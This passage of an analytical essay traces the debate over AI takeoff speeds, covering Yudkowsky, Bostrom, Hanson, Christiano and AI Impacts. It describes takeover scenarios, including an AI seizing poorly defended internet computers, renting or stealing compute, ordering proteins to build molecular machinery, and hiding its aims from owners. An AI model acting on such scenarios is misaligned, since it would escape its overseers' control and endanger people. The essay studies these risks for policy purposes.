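Yudkowsky's main evidence that self-improvement would not fizzle out was the evolution of the human brain. If each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, natural selection should have needed far longer for the later steps. But going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Roughly constant selection pressure seems to have kept producing large gains.

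Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky argued that size alone does not explain human intelligence, because evolution would have produced humans much sooner if quadrupling an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough. When he announced the report, he interpreted the growth as a sign that extra brain tissue became more worthwhile over time, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. On this reading, an AI that improved its software would also get more from each additional computer.

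This part of the case draws on real events, but they are weak evidence about AI. They come from a single lineage, and Yudkowsky described his own account of the timing as "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution selected for surviving offspring, and brains can help with that in ways that have little to do with designing minds. Shulman and Bostrom's caution about arguments from evolution also applies, since only a species whose brains kept improving could study its own fossils. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, because several million years is long enough for many complex adaptations to evolve.

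The fossil evidence suggests that returns did not collapse between apes and people. Even at its strongest, it bears only on how difficult improvement is, and gives no reason to expect a takeoff to last weeks instead of decades. Yudkowsky had to look to computers for such a reason.

### Computers already built

Most inventions spread no faster than people can build them. Yudkowsky thought AI could be an exception because computers had become fast long before anyone knew how to make them think. Once a program used them well, high-grade thinking would suddenly run at machine speed on hardware that already existed. A neuron needs at least a thousandth of a second to recover after firing, while the processors of 2013 performed billions of operations a second, so a machine could do a lot of thinking in a few seconds.

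By then Yudkowsky was careful to say that his argument did not depend on chips continuing to improve. He argued that an AI trying to improve quickly would rewrite its own code, then rent or steal more computing power. He compared an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the gains can be reinvested, the hourly investment is much better, because it multiplies the stake more than 6,000 times over the 8,760 hours in a year. He granted that changes to the code would eventually reach a ceiling, but he expected the AI to be far ahead of people before then.

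He had some evidence that better software can matter this much. In computer chess and similar fields, he wrote, modern programs on a ten-year-old computer usually do better than ten-year-old programs on a modern one. But chess also gives evidence for the fizzle, because each doubling of an unchanged program's computing power raises its rating by only the same amount. People also took years to find the better algorithms, so these large software gains don't show that a machine could find similar ones in an afternoon.

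In the 2013 scenario, once the AI is ahead, it works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses those proteins to build molecular machinery. Yudkowsky was right that software could solve the prediction problem. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved it for single proteins in 2020, but AlphaFold was a specialised program that could not redesign itself. The solution did not require an AI anywhere near superintelligence, and molecular factories did not follow shortly afterwards.

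### Weeks or hours, in one project

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the 2008 debate between the two as a book. At the end of the debate, Yudkowsky said he expected a fast and local increase in capability, where "fast" meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He thought the AI would end up far more intelligent than anything else around and able to produce in a short time technology that would take people decades.

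He later allowed for a slower takeoff, writing in 2013 that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be "months or years, or days or seconds". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view as a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. These ranges matter for the AI exception because a government can do nothing useful in a few seconds, but in a few years it can pass an emergency law or shut down a data centre. A takeoff at the upper end of the range is also no longer a hard takeoff.

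Yudkowsky expected gains to stay within one project, mainly because each improvement becomes an input to the next, so a small head start gives a larger advantage when everyone is improving faster. Suppose two projects follow the same path four weeks apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 5 per cent ahead, but if it doubles every week, the leader is ahead by a factor of 16. He also thought that an AI could take over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Unlike a good design, which many projects can use at once, a computer held by one AI would be unavailable to the others. And he expected AI projects with different aims to share less than ordinary scientists do, particularly if they saw themselves as racing for a single prize.

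These arguments rest on incentives, not historical cases, and most of them assume a fast takeoff. At the slower rate of growth, the leader's 5 per cent would hardly matter. The comparisons with bonds and uranium don't favour a single project over many. Yudkowsky himself asked whether one AI "or a global population of AIs" might go critical. Hanson objected mainly to the claim that takeoff would happen within one project, arguing that improvements usually come in many small pieces from many places.

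### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the argument to a much larger audience with *Superintelligence* in 2014. Its fourth chapter reduces the question of speed to one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more of the effort than everyone else combined.

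For example, a system past the crossover might have an intelligence of 100, in arbitrary units, and do all the work of improving itself. Its optimisation power would then equal its intelligence. If recalcitrance stayed at 2, the system would gain 100 ÷ 2 = 50 in the first year and 150 ÷ 2 = 75 in the second, and it would keep growing by half every year. A human team with a constant optimisation power of 100 would add only 50 a year.

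Now suppose that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, from 2 at the start to 3 when intelligence reaches 150. The gain in the second year is 150 ÷ 3 = 50, the same as in the first, because the system's research ability and the difficulty of its task have grown by the same proportion. If recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence, it reaches 4.5 after a year, and the second gain is only 33.

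| Recalcitrance | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Intelligence after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50 | 75 | 5,767 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 50 | 50 | 600 |
| Rises with the square of intelligence | 50 | 33 | 342 |

The AI improves itself in every row, but growth accelerates only in the top one, where recalcitrance is constant. Showing that AI can improve AI therefore wouldn't be enough to show that growth will accelerate, and economists have since worked out in more detail what determines whether it does. Even constant recalcitrance isn't enough for a hard takeoff, because the system in the top row takes ten years to grow 58-fold. Recalcitrance would also have to be very low. If it were 0.02 instead of 2, and each improvement took effect at once, intelligence would double about every five days.

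Bostrom gave reasons to think recalcitrance might be that low around the human level. There could be spare hardware, as Yudkowsky had argued, and a system that learned to read with understanding could quickly absorb everything people had written. Optimisation power would meanwhile jump, first because success attracts money and researchers and then because the system contributes to its own improvement. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the chapter, found the case for low recalcitrance weak because spare hardware and unread text can each give a boost only once, and developers had probably used up both already. A hard takeoff would then depend mostly on rising effort, and *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* observes that in many fields returns diminish as effort accumulates. Bostrom also offered no unit of intelligence, and without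 one nobody can measure recalcitrance or find out which row of the table AI is in.

His three speeds are more useful for the AI exception than his formula, because he defined them by what people would have time to do:

| Takeoff | Duration | What politics could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try policies one after another, train experts, negotiate treaties and build new institutions |
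| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions to the problem, with little time to test answers or create new bodies |
| Fast | Minutes to days | Almost nothing beyond what people had prepared in advance |

Bostrom didn't rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought a quicker one more likely. The American response to exploding boilers would fit only within a slow takeoff, so trial and error could fail even in a moderate one, which would take longer than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours.

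### One attempt

If the takeoff is hard, the case for treating AI as an exception follows fairly directly. People may have no accident to learn from, as they did with burst boilers, because the early systems are too weak to cause a serious accident, and the first system that can cause one can also prevent people from correcting it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that plans which depend on people "reacting to and restraining or punishing AIs" would probably fail in the long run, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could largely determine the future. People would have to get those preferences right in advance, on the first attempt.

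Yudkowsky said that a hard takeoff could turn out well or badly depending on the AI's goals. He thought it possible, though difficult, to design an AI whose goals were good and stayed good while it changed itself. Fermi's pile worked safely the first time because his theory came before his experiment. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky described the opposite approach, in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without any deep understanding of how the combined system works, and still expect it to be friendly. He saw this as one route to a global catastrophe.

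He returned to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book claims that the default result of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. It applies the old worry about systems nobody understands to modern AI, which developers train instead of writing line by line. It still refers to nuclear engineering, now as an example of a field with very little room for error, and it keeps the claim that people get only one attempt. It mostly drops the attempt to show that an AI rewriting its own code would rise from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours. Self-improvement remains a way for things to get worse quickly, but the argument no longer depends on it.

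The claim that there is only one attempt can still hold after this change, because speed is not its only basis. At some point there will be a first AI that people could not stop if it turned against them. Every earlier test will have been on systems that people could stop, and a system might behave well because it can be stopped. Nobody can test beforehand how an AI will behave once people can't stop it, whether reaching that point takes a week or thirty years.

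The claim that there will be no warning depends on speed. If the transition took thirty years, people would see many systems nearly strong enough to escape control, and some would probably fail in ways that were costly, public and survivable. These failures would be imperfect evidence about later systems, but similar accidents led Congress and engineers to act on boilers. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky's answer was that very little would happen, because the whole transition would be over in weeks. Without that answer, the case for treating AI as an exception depends much more on how closely the failures of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones.

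## Hanson's reply that progress is spread out, 2008 to 2023

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, accepted much of Yudkowsky's picture. He expected machines to become better than people at nearly every mental task, and the economy to grow far faster once they did. But he disagreed about where the progress would happen. He thought it would come from thousands of contributors who sell or copy one another's improvements, so one small project could not go from obscurity to control of the world while everyone else made no progress. If so, the first dangerous AI systems would appear among many rivals of similar strength, and people could learn from their failures as they had learned from burst boilers.

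### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. Its founders have tools that help improve one another, as a better lathe might cut better screws for the next lathe. They plan to spend millions improving the tools this way in private, selling a few minor patents but keeping everything important until their costs are so low that they can dominate most industries. Hanson asks readers to imagine being venture capitalists and say what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance.

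UberTool's loop is a form of recursive self-improvement that still involves people. Hanson agreed that such loops are real and contribute to growth, but he thought they usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been strong and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate much. Yudkowsky commented that UberTool would need an invention on the order of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that farming was too low a standard. But if an innovation really did look much larger than farming, he saw no reason to expect it to have a smaller effect.

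Hanson's next post was about Douglas Engelbart, a real engineer who could have made a similar claim. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed his team would take over the world, but Hanson knew of nobody who had come closer to carrying out UberTool's plan.

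Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern demonstration would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tool.

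Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He used "recursivity" for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse made Engelbart's engineers quicker at using a computer, but it didn't improve their brains the way an AI might improve its own code. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

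Engelbart's story is good evidence that using tools to build better tools does not by itself put one team ahead of the world. It is much weaker evidence about a loop that also improves the thinker, which nobody had built. It is also a single case, and the team ran short of money.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more about what lets one competitor pull far ahead. Hanson listed about fifteen factors that affect the gap between competitors. It grows, for example, if earlier wins make later wins easier or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if rivals can see each other's work, follow the same standards or need each other's products. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson credited the more even spread mainly to information becoming "leakier". Yudkowsky accepted every factor and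 added several of his own, but they disagreed about which would matter most for AI, with Yudkowsky stressing cumulative advantage and Hanson stressing information leaks.

### Faster than everyone else combined

Hanson stated his objection most directly in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* collected in *Our Future* with his other posts on the subject. He argued that a project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources can overtake the world only by improving faster than the world does, and everyone else is already trying to innovate as well as they can. A project with a thousandth of the world's research effort must be about a thousand times as productive as the others to produce as many improvements as all of them together.

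Feedback doesn't obviously supply this advantage. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but it does so for everyone who can buy it. The project could keep its improvements to itself, but then it would lose the revenue that pays for further work.

Hanson also thought the project would need a very large number of improvements. In his view, "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, and a brain is good at them because it contains many well-honed parts, or modules. A program that innovates well across a wide range probably needs thousands of good modules, and a much better innovator needs thousands of better ones. In his years in AI, he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. He compared people who hope for a single decisive invention to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal,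 and who might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

Hanson's argument about secrecy has a gap. A secretive project can still read and buy what everyone else produces, so it has the world's public knowledge as well as its own discoveries. The revenue it loses through secrecy matters little if a government or a rich parent company funds it. Hanson's argument therefore also requires the project's private discoveries to stay small compared with public knowledge. That has been normal in most industries, but Yudkowsky claimed it would change once an AI did the research.

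Yudkowsky also doubted that AI projects would have much to trade. In 2008, AI programs differed so much in design that knowledge learned by one was of little use to another. He argued that even two AIs of the same design would form their own concepts of an apple and then build further thoughts on them in what were, in effect, different languages. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that scores the debate, quotes Hanson's answer that most new technologies arrive in a dizzying variety of styles and then converge. Inventors once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Hanson expected AI designs to converge too, which would make sharing easier.

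### The betterness explosion

In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), Hanson parodied the argument that self-improvement leads to a takeover. Suppose someone discovers the basics of a grand theory of betterness. She uses it to improve her health, wealth and work ethic, as well as the theory itself. After several rounds she is so much better that she can build a better business or a better army, and soon she may own or conquer the world. So it seems very important that the first person to find the theory be nice.

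Hanson thought this story was silly because "betterness" describes what people want, and nobody should expect one discovery to increase all of it. He said the same of "intelligence" as Yudkowsky and others used the word. Making something broadly smarter means improving a wide range of its abilities, and there is usually no quick way to do that. He allowed an exception for a mind that something is holding back, such as a person too drugged to think, whose abilities improve together when the drug wears off.

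Hanson had made the same point about cities a year earlier. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars, mainly because of how people have organised the city. Yet nobody fears that a genius will discover a deep theory of cities, design a perfect one and use the profits to enslave everyone else. Cities work well because people have got a great many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

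One reader of Overcoming Bias called the parody a straw man, because nothing links a better cup of tea to a better car, whereas a common mechanism might well support many kinds of intelligent behaviour. This reader quoted Hanson's reply that theories of betterness can exist but "are unlikely to add great power". Another reader pointed out that improvement doesn't need a theory. Someone with a mind in software could add a batch of neurons, see whether the mind ran mazes better, and keep the change if it did.

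Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the idea of general intelligence by comparing it with strength. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than the blogger's grandmother is useful because people who are good at one feat of strength tend to be good at others. The blogger argues that intelligence only has to be this sort of concept for an intelligence explosion to make sense. That seems right, but abilities can be correlated and still take a lot of resources to improve, so the comparison doesn't show that an explosion is likely.

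The parody is less convincing now in one respect. Hanson acknowledged in *Foom Update* (2022) that recent AI systems performed impressively on a very wide range of tasks with relatively simple designs and basic algorithms. One method had improved many abilities together, which he had said would rarely happen. However, the method needed enormous models and datasets, and several companies could use it. A method can therefore be general without belonging to a single project, and Hanson's case against a local explosion depends more on who has the method than on how general it is.

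### Diffuse growth that doubles in weeks

Hanson based his own forecast on the history of economic growth, which he divided into long periods, or modes, in which the economy doubled at a fairly steady rate. He usually puts the doubling time at about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for the industrial economy. In *A History Of Foom* (2013), he concluded that growth sped up each time because people had found a better way to share innovations.

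| Mode | Approximate doubling time | What spread innovations faster, according to Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | Culture, meaning the ability to copy other people's behaviour reliably |
| Farming | 1,000 years | Long-distance trade in domesticated seeds and animals |
| Industry | 15 years | Networks of specialists who exchanged results through journals and meetings |

The shift from foraging to farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and the shift from farming to industry multiplied its speed by about 67. If the next speedup is between these two, the doubling time will drop from 15 years to between three and twelve weeks. In 2017, Hanson suggested a doubling time of a month. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he wrote that the economy might double "every few months or faster" after a transition lasting roughly a decade, which he expected some time in the next few centuries.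 He thought AI was the most likely cause, perhaps in the form of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. As a check, he noted that a fully automated factory could already make the equivalent of itself in a few months. Another transition, to even faster growth, might follow within a year or two.

This forecast is based on two earlier jumps, and the figures for foragers are necessarily rough. But it comes from Hanson, the leading critic of the hard takeoff. Progress that is diffuse in his sense can still be fast. An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, even if no firm is ever more than slightly ahead of its competitors.

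Congress took 36 years to pass an effective law on steamboat boilers. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, that response lag is 2.4 doublings. In an economy that doubles every month, 2.4 doublings take about ten weeks, and legislatures would respond in that time if they sped up along with everything else. If they stay at human speed, the economy will be transformed before a committee can report.

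Hanson's first guess was that rates of social change would speed up together. In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), he expected advanced software to develop ways of controlling other software, using institutions descended from today's law, property rights and command hierarchies. People might get some protection by sharing these institutions, because laws that stop programs from stealing from each other may also stop them from stealing from people.

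But Hanson did not think people would be safe if they stood by, because wars and revolutions would come more often in a faster economy. He wrote that those who fail to speed up with the world face larger risks unless they "ally with sped-up protectors". For ordinary people, this means depending on software they may be too slow to supervise.

History gives another reason to worry about who shares in diffuse progress. Hanson compared UberTool with the way humans displaced chimpanzees, farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming. Human culture spread among humans, but chimpanzees got very little from it. AI systems could likewise trade improvements freely with one another, with no single winner, and still leave people behind. Whether people could keep their place depends on whether they own the systems and can enforce their property rights, and a forecast of economic growth doesn't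 predict either.

### The concession of 2017

Hanson's clearest statement of when AI would deserve special treatment is *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, an August 2017 post on his blog. He began by arguing that firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than most individuals and in a sense smarter. Outsiders mostly keep these organisations under control through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving each action or understanding their motives. The people who run an organisation also have good reason to keep control of it, because they lose their investment and face retaliation if they don't.

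Hanson saw no obvious reason why these methods should stop working for organisations that use AI. People knew very little about how future systems would work, so he asked, "why not mostly wait and deal with any such problems later?" This is close to Wildavsky's defence of trial and error, applied to controlling AI.

Hanson said waiting would be a mistake if a small system suddenly outgrew everyone else combined, because it might be too strong for any of these methods to restrain. Safety would then depend on starting with a safe design. He granted that if such an explosion might happen soon, it could make sense for everyone, including people with no part in building AI, to worry now about controlling it. He accepted this reasoning for treating AI as an exception but rejected one of its premises.

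Hanson wrote that believing in a local explosion requires believing that one team, tiny on a global scale, will become better than everyone else combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or improving its own abilities. The team must do this within hours to months, while rival AI teams improve much less. It is not enough, he wrote, to believe that machines will be much smarter than people, that this will happen soon, or that a world of smart machines will innovate much faster.

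Hanson thought society as a whole had little reason to work on AI risk in advance without this scenario. The only other major reason he recognised was a wish to keep all future generations, including artificial ones, under the control of the present one. Each generation has slowly lost control of the world to its successors, and Hanson considered this a very hard problem that was "not obviously worth solving". Some people who reject his conclusion accept his account of growth but care more than he does about whether humans stay in charge, so more evidence about takeoff speeds would not settle this part of the dispute.

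After the August post, some readers complained to Hanson that he had ignored worries about AI that don't depend on an explosion, and he replied in the October post on AI control. He argued that most advanced software would do narrow tasks, where the usual danger is that it does them badly. Broader tasks, such as management, law and government, carry more risk, but he argued that the harm falls mainly on the people who chose to rely on the software. For example, someone who lets an AI choose her dates risks bad dates, and citizens who let an AI tell their police whom to jail risk being jailed themselves.

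The second example is much less reassuring than the first. The people in jail may have opposed the policy, and unlike customers, they can't easily switch to an alternative. Hanson also conceded that "local" harm covers a larger area as institutions coordinate across the world. His argument works well for one firm's bad product, but less well for a system that many governments or banks adopt at about the same time, since they could all come to depend on it before discovering its fault.

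*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to the August post, objects that work can also be urgent because the warning signs that would justify it have already appeared. It points out that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered the work urgent even though he did not think a local explosion very likely. The objection applies both to Hanson's advice and to his claim about what motivates other people. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson said that effort spent now has an opportunity cost and that people would know more about the problem later. He also expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late to act.

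Hanson's advice to wait also relied on his 2017 estimate that advanced AI was several centuries away unless brain emulation came first. He compared early work on controlling it to people a thousand years ago planning how to control complex firms and government agencies. If his estimate is off by a century or two, this comparison fails even if he is right that no project will undergo an intelligence explosion. Near the end of the wait, people would have systems to study but perhaps very little time to learn how to control them.

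### Much less than one per cent

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), written after ChatGPT's release, Hanson still put the probability of the explosion scenario at "much less than one percent". He reasoned that large sudden advances are rare in technology, that few techniques improve a broad range of abilities, and that few powerful techniques stay secret within one project for long. A technique with all these properties should be rarer still. The scenario also requires the AI to become an agent with its own goals, its values to change radically as it grows, and its owners to miss the change despite testing it heavily.

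For illustration, if the rare properties were independent and each had a one in ten chance, the chance of all three together would be one in a thousand. But a company would try hardest to keep a large advance secret if it improved many abilities, and an AI that has become a capable agent may be more likely to hide its aims from its owners. If the properties are linked in these ways, the combined probability could be well above the product of the separate probabilities, though still low.

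In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson compared controlling AI with controlling managers, who take some of an organisation's wealth for themselves as "rents". He thought human owners might lose two or four times as much to AI managers as they now lose to human ones and still grow richer. He expected some ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each would be a small part of the economy. He also thought that a transition of about a decade was "plenty" of time for standard testing to reveal whether systems were doing what their owners wanted.

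A decade is plenty of time to test software, and the owners would have strong reasons to do it, but Congress took more than three decades to act on boilers. Hanson's confidence therefore depends on companies finding and fixing the important faults themselves, as the boiler makers often did, and on the owners wanting to fix them.

Hanson worried more that rules meant to slow AI progress would stop it, as he thought regulation had done to nuclear power. He also noted that bursts of alarm about automation had come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s, each after impressive demonstrations, and that the predicted explosion had never followed.

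In 2022 and 2023, Hanson could fairly point out that the new language models did not improve themselves and looked very unlike the broad, self-directed agents in the explosion scenario. Developers have since used AI systems more and more to help build the next ones, so this observation no longer gives his argument the support he drew from it.

### Scoring the predictions

By 2023, it was possible to check some of the predictions Yudkowsky and Hanson had made between 2008 and 2013. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews their predictions and concludes that Hanson's record is probably a little better.

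| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts coded by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI projects easily share what their systems have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help the others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
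| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need knowledge that people have built up? | Very little | A great deal | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, mostly from many small ones | Depends on the reading |

Computing power is probably the most important item for the hard takeoff. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person. An AI on such a machine might improve itself overnight by finding better algorithms. By contrast, the deep learning boom took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program that used mostly existing techniques but ran on graphics chips, which let its makers train a much larger network. From then until 2020, the computing power in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. One commenter found that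 algorithms became about 44 times as efficient over those years, while the computing power per training run grew more than 10,000-fold.

Other commenters objected that researchers first had to find algorithms that could use the extra computing power. They argued that sending the key papers back to 2008 would have sped up progress more than sending the chips. Nobody can test this, but an AI that needs vast numbers of chips has to buy, rent or steal them, which takes time and is easier to notice than a program rewriting itself in a basement. The need for chips also limits the competition to organisations that can afford them, so evidence against Yudkowsky's basement project is not necessarily evidence for Hanson's broad economy of many small contributors.

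The evidence on sharing is better for Hanson. AI designs have converged on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer, so an improvement to transformers can help with language, images and speech. But some of the retrospective's readers disputed the claim that systems now share what they have learned. Developers usually train a new large language model from scratch, and averaging two models' internal settings works only if the models shared a starting point and early training. Other readers answered that people can train one model on another's output or join a language model to an image model. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong about how well methods would transfer, but closer to the truth about how well trained systems could share what they had learned. The transfer of methods probably matters more to the size of a leader's advantage, because a rival that learns the method can train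 its own system.

Yudkowsky and Hanson each have a striking example on data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky cited it as proof that AI could discard centuries of accumulated human skill. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Language models are far more general, and they learn from a large part of everything people have written, which supports Hanson's view that accumulated content matters. He was wrong about Cyc because he expected people to enter the content by hand and did not foresee that a simple program could learn it from text. In a shorter scorecard, another commenter judged that Yudkowsky had clearly won on short timelines and general designs, and Hanson on the importance of capital and of large projects that sell their output to the world.

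That last prediction bears most directly on whether AI would have one winner or many. A commenter who thought the evidence favoured Yudkowsky on algorithms also observed that any technology company with the right researchers could usually raise enough money to get close to the best existing models. So, as Hanson expected, AI as of 2023 had several competing developers, and no project had left the others behind.

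This record comes from years in which people did nearly all the research. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead after AI took over that work, so the absence of such a leader by 2023 is only modest evidence against him. Small leads would also matter more once AI did the research. If capability doubled every month, as the economy might in Hanson's forecast, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival would have a system 64 times as capable. To keep up, rivals would have to copy the leader's improvements in days or weeks, and the companies with the best systems would have to keep selling access to them.

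## Fast progress without a jump, and risks that need no jump, 2018 to 2025

By 2018 the best-known case for gradual progress came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who rejected a sudden jump but did not expect AI to advance slowly. In *Takeoff Speeds*, a post from that year, he argued that fairly powerful systems would transform the world before extremely powerful ones existed, so a "slow" takeoff meant larger effects sooner. The debate over whether takeoff would be sudden or slow began to shift to whether it would be sudden or continuous, and a continuous takeoff can be very fast.

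### Christiano's test

Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year, a wording that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss in the transcript of a later exchange. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If output doubles in T years, it grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

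| Doubling time | Annual growth | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% | Roughly the present rate |
| 15 years | 4.7% | Fastest doubling so far |
| 8 years | 9.1% | Must come before a two-year doubling |
| 4 years | 18.9% | Must come before a one-year doubling |
| 2 years | 41.4% | |
| 1 year | 100% | |

In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano's list of doubling times since the year 0, the fastest past doubling of output ended in 1975. A world that passes his test for a slow takeoff doubles its output in four years, which is about four times as fast. The one-year doubling can follow immediately, so output could quadruple in five years even in a slow takeoff. At the four-year pace, output would double nine times, a 512-fold increase, in the 36 years that Congress needed to pass an effective boiler law.

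The test is flawed because it doesn't distinguish fast growth from a jump. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop steadily for years while it was too small a part of the economy to show up in the total. A reply to that post works through a simple case, in which AI can do anything people do and total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier, AI produced only 1/81 as much, so its growth since then has nearly doubled the total. Ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, and the case narrowly passes the test.

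If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces half as much as people. By then the total has grown by only about half, plus any growth in what people produce. This scenario fails the test even though AI output grew smoothly throughout.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, raised the more basic objection that people would probably pass the point of no return with AI before economic growth sped up at all, in which case the statistics would give no warning. A later report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff by what AI could do. Takeoff lasts from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, until it could automate all of them.

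Christiano expected AI progress to follow a smooth curve mostly for economic reasons. He argued that if someone could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone else could have raised half as much to train a less powerful AI that could still transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that before any system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system would already have done so in a month.

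He did not expect this to take long, though. In the 2021 exchange he imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research as a whole, then doubling it again after six months, and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, every doubling after the first would fit inside one year. There would be no jump during that year, but a legislature would probably not have time to hold a second hearing.

### Jumps in the history of technology

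AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most thorough attempt to find out how often technologies jump. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin and the atomic bomb, and found a measure of progress for each. They then calculated how many years early each advance had arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. It has made a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate in only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

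They called a discontinuity substantial if it equalled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equalled at least a hundred. Of 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial discontinuity and 15 had a large one. Many of these discontinuities were doubtful because the earlier data were thin. For example, two eighteenth-century cotton gins seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but this could easily reflect ignorance about earlier gins. Grace (2020), summarising the project, counts ten events that clearly produced a large discontinuity, five that clearly produced a smaller one, and 48 less certain cases.

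Nuclear weapons, one of the ten, advanced the energy released per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of progress. The first transatlantic telegraph cable advanced message speed by about 2,000 years. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years of progress.

These counts exaggerate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that they thought might contain one. On average, a trend had one clear, large discontinuity per thousand years. The kind of measure also mattered a great deal:

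| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10+ years | With a jump of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A feature here is something good to have that falls well short of what most of the work is for. The height of buildings can jump whenever someone will pay for an Eiffel Tower, but their usefulness seems to improve in smaller steps. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smooth where many people are working hard on the thing being measured. But the sample is small, and the atomic bomb is a difficult case for his view. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, so the bomb might not have stood out on a chart of destruction per dollar. Energy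 per unit of weight mattered more, because a bomb with so much energy for its weight let one aeroplane destroy a city.

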